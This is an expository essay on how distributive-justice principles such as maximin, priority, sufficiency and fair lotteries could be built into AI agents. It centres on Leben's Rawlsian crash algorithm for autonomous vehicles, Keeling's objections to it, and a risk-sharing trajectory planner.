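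Prioritarians are indifferent, because the two moves offer the same gain from the same level with the same probability. Lange would choose the countryside, since Chloe would be worse off than her sister and Anne would be better off than hers. Rank weights of 2 and 1 also favour the countryside, with an average score of 1.65 compared with 1.55 for the coast. A prioritarian can reply that Daisy's good luck doesn't make Chloe's illness worse. That seems right, but Chloe might still reasonably mind being ill when Daisy isn't.

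### The price of maximin

Maximin comes from John Rawls's *difference principle*. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson (2018) also calls this principle the maximin equity criterion. Rawls argued that people would choose the principle behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they don't know who they are and, unlike Harsanyi's chooser, cannot assign a probability to being any particular person.

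Maximin protects whoever is worst off, however much everyone else loses. It ranks 11, 11, 11 above 100, 100, 10, although two people lose 89 units each so that the third can gain one. The ranking would be the same if a million people lost 89 units each. Leximin gives the same result, because it compares the others only when there is a tie. The other formulas that favor the worse off rank 100, 100, 10 well ahead, unless they give enormous weight to the bottom. For example, the rank-weighted score would fall from 330 to 66.

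Rawls's own principle is much narrower. It applies only to the main institutions of society, which he calls its basic structure, and only after they have secured equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and adequate savings for the future. Institutions that hurt almost everyone for a tiny gain to the worst off may be rare. But that doesn't protect a machine making a single decision from facing such a trade-off, which matters for the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal to use maximin in car crashes.

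### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that morality requires that everyone have enough, not that everyone have the same amount. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi repeat one of his examples in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

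In that example the threshold is a fact about human bodies, but for well-being in general someone has to choose it, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that 50 is enough and 49 is not. With a threshold of 40, everyone has enough under both Y and Z, so the agent needs another principle to break the tie (maximizing the sum would favor Y). With a threshold of 50, one person falls short under Y, so the agent chooses Z without needing a tie-breaker.

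Counting how many people reach the threshold can also ignore large gains below it. If the threshold is 50, lifting one person from 49 to 50 improves the count, but lifting another from 5 to 45 does not. A designer can avoid this by adding up how far people fall short, but then the choice among the three rosters depends on the threshold. Z wins if it is between 40 and 55, Y if it is between 55 and 80, and X if it is above 80. In Frankfurt's food example, this method would also fail to distinguish saving eight people from saving nobody, because ten people who are each one unit short and two people who are each five units short both have a total shortfall of ten.

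### Moving well-being from one person to another

Economists often test such formulas with the *Pigou–Dalton condition*, named after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It requires that moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes the outcome better, provided that nothing is lost in the transfer and the worse-off person doesn't end up better off than the other. For example, if the agent moves five units in roster Y from the person at 70 to the person at 60, both end up at 65, and a formula that meets the condition must rank this outcome as better.

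| | Before: 70, 60, 40 | After: 65, 65, 40 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 170 | 170 | No change |
| Square roots | 22.437 | 22.449 | Better |
| Nash product | 168,000 | 169,000 | Better |
| Rank weights | 310 | 315 | Better |
| Sum of gaps | 60 | 50 | Better |
| Maximin | 40 | 40 | No change |
| Leximin | 40, then 60 | 40, then 65 | Better |
| People with at least 70 | 1 | 0 | Worse |

Square-root priority, rank weights, leximin and the sum of gaps always satisfy the condition. So does the Nash product, as long as everyone's well-being is above zero. Such a transfer never changes the sum of well-being. Under maximin, it makes no difference if the worst-off person stays where she was. Counting people above a threshold can rate the transfer as making things worse, because it may pull someone below the line without lifting anyone over it. Adding up shortfalls avoids that mistake, but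 a transfer between two people who are both below the line doesn't change the total.

The Pigou–Dalton condition is quite weak, because it only covers transfers that preserve the total, and real transfers usually change it. If an agent takes 20 units from someone at 90 and delivers only 5 to someone at 10, the Nash product rises from 900 to 1,050, but the sum of square roots falls from 12.65 to 12.24. Both formulas satisfy the condition, but this transfer is an improvement only under the Nash product.

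### Claims

All of these formulas treat people as interchangeable, so swapping two names never changes a score. This is a good safeguard against favouritism, but the formulas therefore cannot take into account that one motorcyclist put on a helmet or that a clinic promised someone an appointment.

In the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, a person has a claim to a good when a reason for them to receive it is also a duty owed to them. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) separates the strength of a claim from its amount. For example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. The claims differ in amount but are equally strong, so he should pay the same share of each, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. In another example, Anna and Beta have a joint project worth 20, on which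 Anna worked one day a week and Beta three. Each has a claim to the full 20, but Beta's is three times as strong, so Anna gets 5 and Beta 15.

On Broome's theory, Romeo would be just as fair if he paid 5 and 15 and kept the rest, or if he paid nothing. Broome agrees that claims ought to be satisfied, but thinks this requirement comes from another part of morality. Wintein and Heilmann consider it part of fairness and put it before proportionality when the two conflict. This disagreement doesn't change what Romeo should do, but an agent that followed only Broome's principle of fairness could distribute none of the medicine.

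A bigger problem for a designer is working out how strong each claim is. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that whether young patients should come before old ones when medical resources are scarce depends on what the patients have a claim to. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger claim, but if they only have a claim to treatment when they are ill, age makes no difference. Broome's theory leaves such questions to further moral argument.

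### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Some goods cannot be shared. Suppose Ann and Ben are both dying and have equal claims to the last dose of a drug. The agent could give it to Ann, so that Ben certainly dies, or toss a coin. One person dies either way, and under Harsanyi's theory the two options are equally good, because a lottery between equally good outcomes has the same value as each of them. Most people think the coin toss is fairer, and as Piller recounts, the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's view conflicts with what people feel about justice.

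The coin toss is fairer *ex ante*, before anyone knows the result, but not *ex post*, in the outcome, because one person still lives and the other dies. A third option shows that a choice can also be fairer ex post without being fairer ex ante.

| | Ann gets the dose | A coin decides who gets it | A coin decides whether both live or both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chances of living (Ann, Ben) | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
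| Possible outcomes | One lives | One lives | Both live, or neither does |

Someone who cares only about chances will rank the second and third options equally, while someone who cares only about equal outcomes will rank the first two equally and prefer the third.

In a program, the ex ante and ex post approaches differ in the order of two operations. An ex ante agent averages each person's well-being over the possible outcomes and then applies its principle, while an ex post agent applies the principle to each outcome and then averages the scores. The order makes no difference to the plain sum, but it does to the other principles. If living counts as 1 and dying as 0, ex ante maximin scores the three options 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and ex post maximin scores them 0, 0 and 0.5. Gustafsson notes that no single number can represent leximin's ranking of outcomes in general, so there is no straightforward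 way to average it.

Gustafsson uses a gamble to argue against ex post maximin. Option A gives Alice 5 and Bob 1, or the reverse, with equal probability. Option B gives them 2 each for certain. The worst-off person gets 1 under A and 2 under B, so ex post maximin selects B. But Alice and Bob would each get 3 on average under A, so A is the better prospect for both. Gustafsson concludes that people behind the veil of ignorance could tell, without knowing who they were, that the principle was against their interests.

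Rawls preferred an ex ante version, which would select A. Gustafsson attributes an argument for B to Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. Under A, somebody will end up at 1 however the gamble turns out. An egalitarian who knew the result in advance would prefer B whatever the result was, so perhaps she should prefer B now. This argument is persuasive to someone who already cares about equality in outcomes, as an agent's designers might, but not to Rawls's parties, who are looking after themselves.

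Broome argues that lotteries are valuable because equal chances partly substitute for equal shares. Ann and Ben have equal claims to the drug but cannot both have it, so a coin toss gives each an equal chance. Giving the drug to neither would be perfectly fair in Broome's sense, and a lottery is only second best. The agent should still hold the lottery, because saving a life matters more than perfect fairness. When less is at stake, people sometimes make the opposite choice. Piller describes children who would rather forgo a family outing than toss a coin and see a sibling win.

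An agent that aims to give people fair chances also needs to remember who has already had one. If Ben loses the coin toss and the agent then assesses the situation afresh, it will find that Ben is certain to die and that another toss would give him and Ann equal chances again. By its own principle, it should toss again, and keep tossing until they both die. Winfield's rescue robot, which also kept no record of its choices, made a similar mistake.

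### Whether the numbers count

Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), defends tossing a coin even when the choice is between saving one person and saving five. He imagines six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. A coin toss gives everyone a 50% chance and saves three people on average instead of five. Taurek would still toss the coin because nobody suffers the combined loss of the five, just as many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's having a migraine.

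Taurek's case for flipping a coin instead of saving the five depends on refusing to add up losses across people, not on concern for the worst off. Maximin is indifferent between the two groups, because somebody dies whichever group the agent saves, and leximin, square-root priority and rank weights all favour saving the five.

In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) agrees with Taurek that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but he would save the five without a toss because he thinks the greater good overrides fairness. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, also denies that we have to choose between valuing numbers and valuing equal chances. As Ben Bradley describes Lawlor's compromise, the chance of survival that a coin toss gives the smaller group has some value, which we have to weigh against the extra deaths the toss may cause. With 1,000,000 people in one group and 1,000,001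 in the other, a toss would give a million people a chance they would otherwise lack, at the risk of only one extra death.

Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, thinks it is a mistake to use any lottery to decide which group to save when the groups differ in size. In Bradley's example, the Joker has captured Alice, Bob and Carol and will divide them at random into a group of two and a group of one. Batman must choose whether to save the larger or the smaller group. Saving the larger group gives each hostage a two-thirds chance of survival, while tossing a coin would reduce that chance to one half. Even someone who wants to give everyone the greatest equal chance should therefore choose the larger group.

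The Joker then puts Alice and Bob in one group and Carol in the other, but he loses the form, so Batman has to fill it in again at one o'clock. Taurek's principle now requires a coin toss, because only that gives all three an equal chance. Bradley finds it absurd that Batman should change his answer, because he knew at noon that the groups might turn out like this and has learned nothing relevant since.

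A lottery weighted by numbers, which the philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed, has the same problem. It would give Alice and Bob a two-thirds chance and Carol a one-third chance. If Batman also used it at noon, everyone's chance would be only five-ninths.

The argument is especially strong for machines, because their designers are usually in Batman's position at noon, writing the rule before anyone knows who will be in the smaller group. Taurek's own case is an exception. The patient who needs the whole supply presumably has a medical condition that requires a larger dose. People with that condition know in advance that they will lose to any group of two or more who need less, whenever a machine applies the rule. They never had the two-thirds chance that Carol had at noon, so Bradley's example doesn't show that they are wrong to ask for at least an occasional lottery.

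### What the agent has to measure

The principles differ in how much an agent must know about people before it can use them.

| Principle | What the agent must know |
|---|---|
| Sum | How one person's gain compares with another's loss |
| Maximin and leximin | Which of two people is worse off |
| Sum of gaps and rank weights | Both of these |
| Square-root priority | Both of these, and where zero is on the common scale |
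| Nash product | The ratio of each person's levels under different options, counted from that person's own zero |
| Counting people who have enough | Who is above the threshold |

The position of zero can change which roster ranks best. If we add 100 to every number in the three rosters, the gaps and gains stay the same, and the same rosters still rank best under the sum, maximin and rank weights. But under the Nash product and square-root priority, the best roster changes from Y to X. A designer who uses either of them has to say what zero means, for example death, or a life barely worth living.

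Comparing units is harder. Suppose the third person is reserved and reports only half the well-being the others would report in his place. His true levels are then 20, 80 and 100. The sum now selects Y (210, against 200 for each of the others) instead of X. Maximin also selects Y, because the worst-off person has 60 under Y and 50 under Z. Only the Nash product is sure to give the same ranking as before, since doubling one person's numbers doubles every product. This is an advantage, but it also means an agent using the product cannot tell when one person's gain is truly larger than another's.

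We can't compare two people's well-being by watching what they choose. The standard method, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, infers a scale for each person from their choices between gambles. If Ann is indifferent between a quiet year at home and an even chance of a very good year or a very bad one, the quiet year is halfway between the other two on her scale. Ben's choices give a scale for him in the same way. But their choices don't show whether the distance from a very bad year to a very good one is as large for Ann as for Ben.

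One way round this is to give everyone's scale the same fixed points. Lange sets a life barely worth living at 0 and full health at 1. The arithmetic then works, but only because he assumes that full health is worth the same to everyone. Engineers who use a welfare function as a training objective must make a similar assumption.

Another way is to measure resources, which are easier to count. Rawls identified the least advantaged by their share of *primary goods*, such as income and opportunities. But someone who has to spend half her income on a wheelchair and a carer is worse off than a healthy person with the same income. Measuring resources also makes it easy to confuse priority for the worse off with the diminishing returns of money, which a utilitarian accepts. Taking the square root of *income* may reflect only those diminishing returns. To give priority to the worse off as well, the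 designer has to apply a second concave function to the well-being that the income produces.

The agent also needs a period over which to measure well-being. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off in their lives as a whole, to people who are worse off at the time, or to the most urgent needs. He imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. Everyone involved would prefer the holiday to that much relief. The holidays come first if priority depends on whole lives, but not if it depends on urgent need. A scheduling agent in a clinic has data on patients' current symptoms but very little on their lives as a whole, so it will tend to favor urgent needs whether or not its designers intended that.

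Parfit also warns that exact figures for well-being are misleading, because he thinks the differences between people are themselves imprecise, not just hard to measure. A designer can at least check whether the agent would make the same choice under other plausible scales. Checking the agent's conduct afterwards is easier for some principles than for others. Hertweck and colleagues point out that the outcome alone shows whether people are equal or have enough. Checking whether an agent followed maximin, priority or the sum also requires knowing which options it rejected, so the agent would need to keep a record of them.

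## A collision algorithm that protects the worst off

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person is best off, is one of the easier principles to program. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Derek Leben (2017) turns it into a procedure for self-driving cars that cannot avoid a crash, and presents it as an alternative to the utilitarian solution. In his proposal, the car should do what a self-interested person would agree to behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, not knowing which person in the crash she will be.

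Keeling (2017), the proposal's most thorough critic, also sees merit in it. In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter of *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*, Keeling notes that moral principles other than utilitarianism are hard to formalise, and that Leben's algorithm gives a verdict in every collision of this kind.

### How the car decides

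The program needs three inputs: the people whom at least one available action might harm, the actions themselves, and each person's probability of surviving each action. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) suggests that the probabilities could come from records of similar accidents, and describes the steps:

1. For each action, find the lowest probability of survival that it gives anyone.
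2. Choose the action for which this lowest probability is highest.
3. If several actions tie, "mask" the tied probability, which means deleting it wherever it occurs, and repeat the first two steps with what is left.
4. If the actions are still tied when nothing is left, pick one of them at random.

In an example from Keeling, swerving left gives Amy a 60% chance of survival and Beth 30%, while swerving right gives Amy 30% and Beth 50%. The lowest chance is 30% either way, so the program sets it aside and compares the remaining chances. The car goes left because 60% is higher than 50%.

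### One passenger and four pedestrians

Suppose four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes and stays on course, it will still hit them. If it swerves, it will hit a wall. Anyone who escapes the collision has a 0.99 chance of survival.

| | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's chance of survival | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Each pedestrian's chance of survival | 0.05 | 0.99 |
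| Lowest chance | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths | 0.01 + 4 × 0.95 = 3.81 | 0.99 + 4 × 0.01 = 1.03 |

The car brakes, because 0.05 is higher than 0.01. This raises the worst chance by four percentage points and costs 2.78 more expected deaths.

If we swap the two low survival chances, so that a pedestrian who is hit has a 0.01 chance and a passenger who hits the wall has 0.05, the car swerves instead, though expected deaths hardly change (3.97 for braking and 0.99 for swerving). The algorithm's choice therefore depends on a difference of a few hundredths, which the car would have to estimate in an instant. Minimising expected deaths is much less sensitive to these estimates. It favours swerving whenever a pedestrian's chance of surviving the collision is below about 0.74, even if the wall is certain to kill the passenger.

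If both numbers are 0.05, the car tosses a coin. Ordinary leximin would swerve, because the second-worst-off person has a 0.05 chance of survival if the car brakes and 0.99 if it swerves. Leben's program doesn't detect this difference, because masking 0.05 removes all four pedestrians from the comparison at once. The program works this way because people behind Leben's veil of ignorance know which survival probabilities each action produces, but not how many people share each one.

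### Who would agree to this rule?

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that whether we find the braking verdict absurd depends on how far we have absorbed Rawls's way of thinking. If we really didn't know who we would be in the crash, we might well favour maximin.

It is hard to see why, since someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and 79% if it swerves. A self-interested person would surely choose to swerve. This is Harsanyi's argument again, and Leben sometimes reasons in a way that leaves him open to it. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), he argues that nobody behind the veil would agree to enslave all Norwegians, because they are just as likely to be Norwegian themselves. But anyone who can say how likely they are to be each person can also work out their average prospects.

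The rule therefore depends on hiding the numbers of people, and Keeling argues that Rawls gives no reason to hide them. Rawls's veil conceals facts that would let people favour themselves, such as their wealth or talents. It does not conceal what the options involve. Knowing that five people die under one option and only one under the other gives nobody an unfair advantage. In Keeling's example, continuing is certain to kill the passenger and four pedestrians, and swerving is certain to kill only the passenger. Swerving is better for four people and worse for no one, but on Keeling's reading Leben's car tosses a coin. (One could program the masking step to avoid this particular result, since only swerving has any probabilities left after the zeros are gone. The coin toss in the 0.05 case would remain.)

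Rawls also never recommended maximin for decisions in general, which he said would be "simply irrational". He thought it made sense behind the veil only under three conditions, and Keeling argues that a crash meets none of them satisfactorily:

- People must not know how likely they are to be in each position. Leben can meet this condition, but only by hiding the numbers.
- The level that maximin guarantees must be good enough that people care little about getting more. In the example it is a 5% chance of survival.
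- The worst result under any other rule must be far below that level. Here it is a 1% chance, and both are terrible.

Rawls also meant his principle for institutions, not for single decisions. As Keeling accepts, none of this refutes the algorithm, but it means Leben needs an argument for it that doesn't rely on Rawls's authority.

Leben's *Ethics for Robots* contains a collision algorithm that protects the worst off. Leben thinks that morality evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures, and that we can judge moral theories by how well they solve it. In one of his games, two players get 2 units each if they cooperate and 1 each if neither does, but one of them could get 1,000 by exploiting the other, who would then get nothing. A utilitarian would tell the victim to accept this, since the total is then 1,000 instead of 4. Under maximin, both should cooperate,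 because the lower payoff is then 2 instead of 0. Libertarianism also forbids the exploitation, but it fails in a different game, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together. It allows either hunter to go after a hare instead, because doing so violates nobody's rights.

This is a decent argument for maximin in games where everyone can gain from cooperating. But in the crash, whichever way the car goes, somebody does much worse than if it had gone the other way, and there is no third option that both the passenger and the pedestrians would prefer. Leben holds that the best theory of cooperation should extend to such dilemmas, but maximin's success in the games is weak evidence that it gives the right answer when nobody can cooperate.

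### What a survival probability leaves out

Some people think a car's program should also account for how many years each person has left. Leben replies that it could, for example with quality-adjusted life years, a measure common in health care that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that cars would then need everyone's score before a collision decision, perhaps from devices that people had to carry, which would cause serious social problems.

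Adding years to maximin can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose the car must hit either someone with 60 years left or someone with 10. If the collision is certain to kill, the worst-off person gets zero years either way, and the tie-break spares the younger one. But if a victim has a 5% chance of survival, the younger person would have 3 years left on average if hit, and the older one half a year. Under maximin, the car now hits the younger person.

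Injuries are a harder problem for Leben's algorithm. According to Keeling, Leben treats broken ribs and whiplash as points on the scale of survival probability, while admitting that some injuries may be as bad as death or worse. Keeling imagines a car that can swerve left or right. If it swerves left, its passenger is certain to survive but with a lifelong debilitating injury. If it swerves right, she has a 1% chance of dying and a 99% chance of being unharmed. Leben's algorithm would steer the car left, because a 100% chance of survival is better than 99%. It would do so however small the risk of death from swerving right.

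Hardly anyone would choose this for herself. On the standard theory of rational choice, someone who prefers no injury to a serious injury, and a serious injury to death, would accept a small enough risk of death to avoid the injury. The passenger therefore could not rationally consent to what the car does to her, even though the algorithm is supposed to rest on consent. The need to protect someone worse off can't justify the car's action either, because nobody else is involved.

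Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, made the same objection to Rawls. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you have to fly, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires you to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want to go. Someone who lived by the rule could never cross a street. Harsanyi argues that maximin makes behaviour depend entirely on very unlikely dangers, however small their probability.

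Leben's program is less vulnerable to this objection than the rule Harsanyi attacked, because it does use probabilities. If one person has a 5% chance of survival, a one-in-a-million risk of death to somebody else will not normally affect the decision. But when nobody faces a grave risk of death, the person with that tiny risk can have the lowest chance of survival on the list, and the program then gives avoiding it priority over preventing any number of injuries that are certain to happen.

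Keeling's remedy is to calculate each person's expected well-being, counting injuries as well as death, and apply maximin only when comparing people. If being unharmed counts as 1, the injury as 0.5 and death as 0, swerving right scores 0.99 and swerving left scores 0.5, so the car swerves right. This seems to be an improvement, and Leben would give up little that he should want to keep. However, the designer has to put injuries and death on one scale that applies to everyone, which isn't necessary when the algorithm compares only survival probabilities.

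### Twenty injured pedestrians

The repaired rule can still injure many people to slightly improve one person's chance of survival. In another of Keeling's cases, the car can swerve left, which certainly kills its passenger and leaves twenty pedestrians unharmed. If it swerves right, the passenger's chance of death falls to 99%, but all twenty pedestrians suffer lifelong debilitating injuries. Under Leben's rule, the car swerves right. Over a hundred such cases, it would save one passenger on average and permanently injure 2,000 pedestrians.

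Leben answers that such cases are unlikely, and that he would always rather be one of the injured pedestrians than the passenger. Keeling finds neither reply convincing. The rarity of the case doesn't justify the car's choice to the pedestrians when it does happen. And while Keeling would also rather lose a limb than die, that doesn't mean we should remove a limb from every human being to prevent a single death. Adding a twenty-first pedestrian would not change the calculation, although Leben wants the car's choice to be justifiable to each person it affects.

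Leben's more general defence is that any moral rule will sometimes give counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, and minimising total harm also gives many such results. Rawls had similarly warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, when what matters is how often and how badly it is wrong. Harsanyi replied that this defence works when the counterexamples concern minor details, but not when they challenge a theory's basic principle. He granted that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism probably agree in most everyday situations, but argued that we can only tell which is better by looking at cases where they disagree. The braking example is such a case for Leben's algorithm, and its only unusual feature is that the car has no third option.

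### A reward for being fragile

Because the program protects whoever has the lowest chance of survival, being that person can be an advantage. In the main example, the car does not swerve into the wall because the passenger would have only a 0.01 chance of surviving the impact. If better airbags raised that chance to 0.06, the car would swerve, and her chance of surviving the encounter would fall from 0.99 to 0.06.

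Such a rule might encourage people to buy less safe cars, though Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that this incentive is probably overstated because these dilemmas will be rare. As with the motorcyclist's helmet, the rule is unfair even if the incentive is weak. The passenger who paid for airbags still loses her protection because she has them, and a rule based only on survival probabilities cannot account for her complaint.

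### A coin toss can do better

Keeling's most interesting objection applies even if we accept both survival probabilities and maximin. If the car swerves left, Anne has no chance of survival and Bob has a 70% chance. If it swerves right, Anne has a 60% chance and Bob has a 1% chance. Leben's algorithm steers the car right because the lowest chance of survival is then 1% instead of zero.

But the car could choose its direction by lottery. If it goes left with probability *x*, Bob's chance is 0.7*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) and Anne's is 0.6(1 − *x*). Their chances are equal, at 32.6% each, when *x* is about 0.457. Someone who wants the lowest chance to be as high as possible should prefer 32.6% to 1%. Leben can hardly object to lotteries in general, since the program already uses one to break ties.

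The same reasoning reverses the conclusion in the main example. A plain coin toss between braking and swerving gives the passenger a 50% chance of survival and each pedestrian a 52% chance.

| | Lowest chance of survival | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 5% | 3.81 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 2.42 |
| Swerving | 1% | 1.03 |

The coin toss is ten times better than braking by Leben's own standard, and it also saves more lives. Leben might argue that people's chances should be judged after the coin has landed, when somebody will have only a 5% or 1% chance of surviving. But a person with a 5% chance of surviving a collision also either lives or dies a moment later. If the car should count that chance, Leben needs a reason for it to ignore the chance that comes from its own coin, and a self-interested person behind the veil would have no reason to treat the two differently.

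Some evidence suggests that people like this kind of rule. Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026), in *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?*, ran three experiments on simplified crash scenarios and found robust support for giving passengers and pedestrians an equal 50:50 chance of survival. The preference held when they described the choice differently and when they added other lotteries. This makes it harder to dismiss the lottery as an idea that interests only philosophers, but its popularity doesn't settle whether equal chances justify the additional deaths. In the example, tossing the coin instead of swerving results in about 1.4 more deaths.

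### From crashes to loans

The 2017 paper dealt with cars, and *Ethics for Robots* extended maximin to rescue drones, home care machines and weapons. Leben's next book, *AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms*, published in May 2025, moves away from emergencies to systems used to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Its case studies include the Apple Card and COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime.

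The new theory still draws on Rawls, but its main principles are different. Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice* lists them as autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact. A system must also be at least minimally accurate, ignore irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity. Miller's list does not include maximin. The closest requirement is the minimum for accuracy, which applies to the system's performance rather than to the prospects of the worst-off person.

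The change of subject may explain much of this. A bank can compare how its model treats thousands of applicants and correct the model if one group does badly. A car with five people in front of it, about to hit somebody, has only one chance to act. The 2025 principles would not settle whether the car should brake or swerve, so the question that the 2017 algorithm tried to answer remains where Keeling's objections left it.

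## Sharing risk in ordinary driving

Leben's rule applies only in the instant before an unavoidable crash, and most cars will never be in one. But any car that overtakes a cyclist has to leave some gap, and a wider gap protects the cyclist while adding to the risk for the car's passengers and people coming the other way. Nobody will probably get hurt on any one occasion, but over millions of occasions some people will, and the usual width of the gap helps determine who. When a car brakes and how much distance it keeps also help determine who gets hurt, as the Munich research institute IEAI points out in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*.

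Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, doubt that ordinary driving involves choosing between people. They think a car can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, if necessary by slowing down near cyclists or keeping more distance. In their view, the car needs a way to weigh claims only when a collision is inevitable or a risky manoeuvre sets one person's safety against another's.

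This is right if a claim to safety is a claim to be safe *enough*. Gaps of 1.5 and 1.7 metres might both be safe enough for everybody, but choosing one over the other still moves some risk between people, and a fleet of cars makes that choice many times a day. Whether the remaining risk matters depends on whether one thinks fairness requires anything more once everyone has enough.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about a case like this. A self-driving car is taking its passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but crossing the solid double yellow line is illegal. The experts consistently put safety first, but they were fairly flexible about the traffic rule and gave some weight to efficiency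 and comfort.

### How one planner chooses a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that distributes these small risks explicitly. Geisslinger and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. The planner repeats four steps for as long as the car is moving:

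1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each path at the best level available.
4. It selects the cheapest path, follows it for one time step and starts again.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To get the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go and how uncertain that prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A, who collides with road user B, the change is

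Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg and travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 20 km/h. Her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2.

A second formula turns this into harm:

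H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and unprotected road users. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The result is roughly the probability that the person suffers at least a serious injury. A person's risk on a given path is the highest value of probability × harm at any moment along it.

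Geisslinger and colleagues leave age, gender and other personal characteristics out of their harm model, and they deliberately do not specify whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. This avoids the trouble that Leben had with injuries. But a collision likely to cause a serious but survivable injury can then score the same as one likely to kill, and the planner treats an 80-year-old pedestrian as no more fragile than a 20-year-old.

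### How much risk is too much

A car cannot drive without accepting some risk. The planner therefore has a *maximum acceptable risk*, and it takes a path above this limit only if every other path is at least as risky. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind her would not, the car stays behind. Speed limits already roughly set how much danger a society will accept in return for mobility. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit, but want an open debate about it.

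Among valid paths, the planner adds up the costs of risk, discomfort and lost time. When it has no valid path, it considers only risk. The risk cost, in the version printed by Geisslinger and colleagues in July 2022, is

J_Risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

where each *w* is a weight that somebody has to choose. (Another copy of the preprint has J_B instead of J_R at the end. This must be a misprint, because the last term would then cancel the first, and total risk would drop out of the formula.) The four terms are:

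- **Total risk**, J_B, is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users.
- **Equality**, J_E, is the average difference between the risks of any two road users.
- **The worst off**, J_M, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on this path, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It ignores how likely that harm is.
- **Responsibility**, J_R, adds up each person's risk multiplied by *r*, a number from 0 to just below 1 that measures how far that person is responsible for the danger.

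Road users can acquire responsibility in three ways: by breaking a traffic rule, by driving a heavy vehicle, or by having had more room to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front. To detect rule-breaking, the planner works out the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. If a collision could happen only outside that area, the road user who left it bears some responsibility.

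Subtracting J_R makes the risks to people responsible for the danger count for less. Geisslinger and colleagues keep *r* below 1 so that everyone's risk always counts for something. They also hope to discourage pedestrians who know that self-driving cars will stop from stepping out in front of them.

### A cyclist, a passenger and an oncoming driver

Suppose a car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist while another driver approaches in the opposite lane. If the car leaves a narrow gap, it has a 40 in a million chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.2. Her risk is therefore 8 in a million, and the other two people have almost none. If the car leaves a wide gap, the chance of hitting her falls to 10 in a million, but there is an 8 in a million chance of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.5 each to the passenger and the oncoming driver.

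| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk (per million) | 8 | 2 |
| Passenger's risk (per million) | 0 | 4 |
| Oncoming driver's risk (per million) | 0 | 4 |
| Total risk, J_B (per million) | 8/3 = 2.67 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Equality, J_E (per million) | 16/3 = 5.33 | 4/3 = 1.33 |
| The worst off, J_M, with γ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

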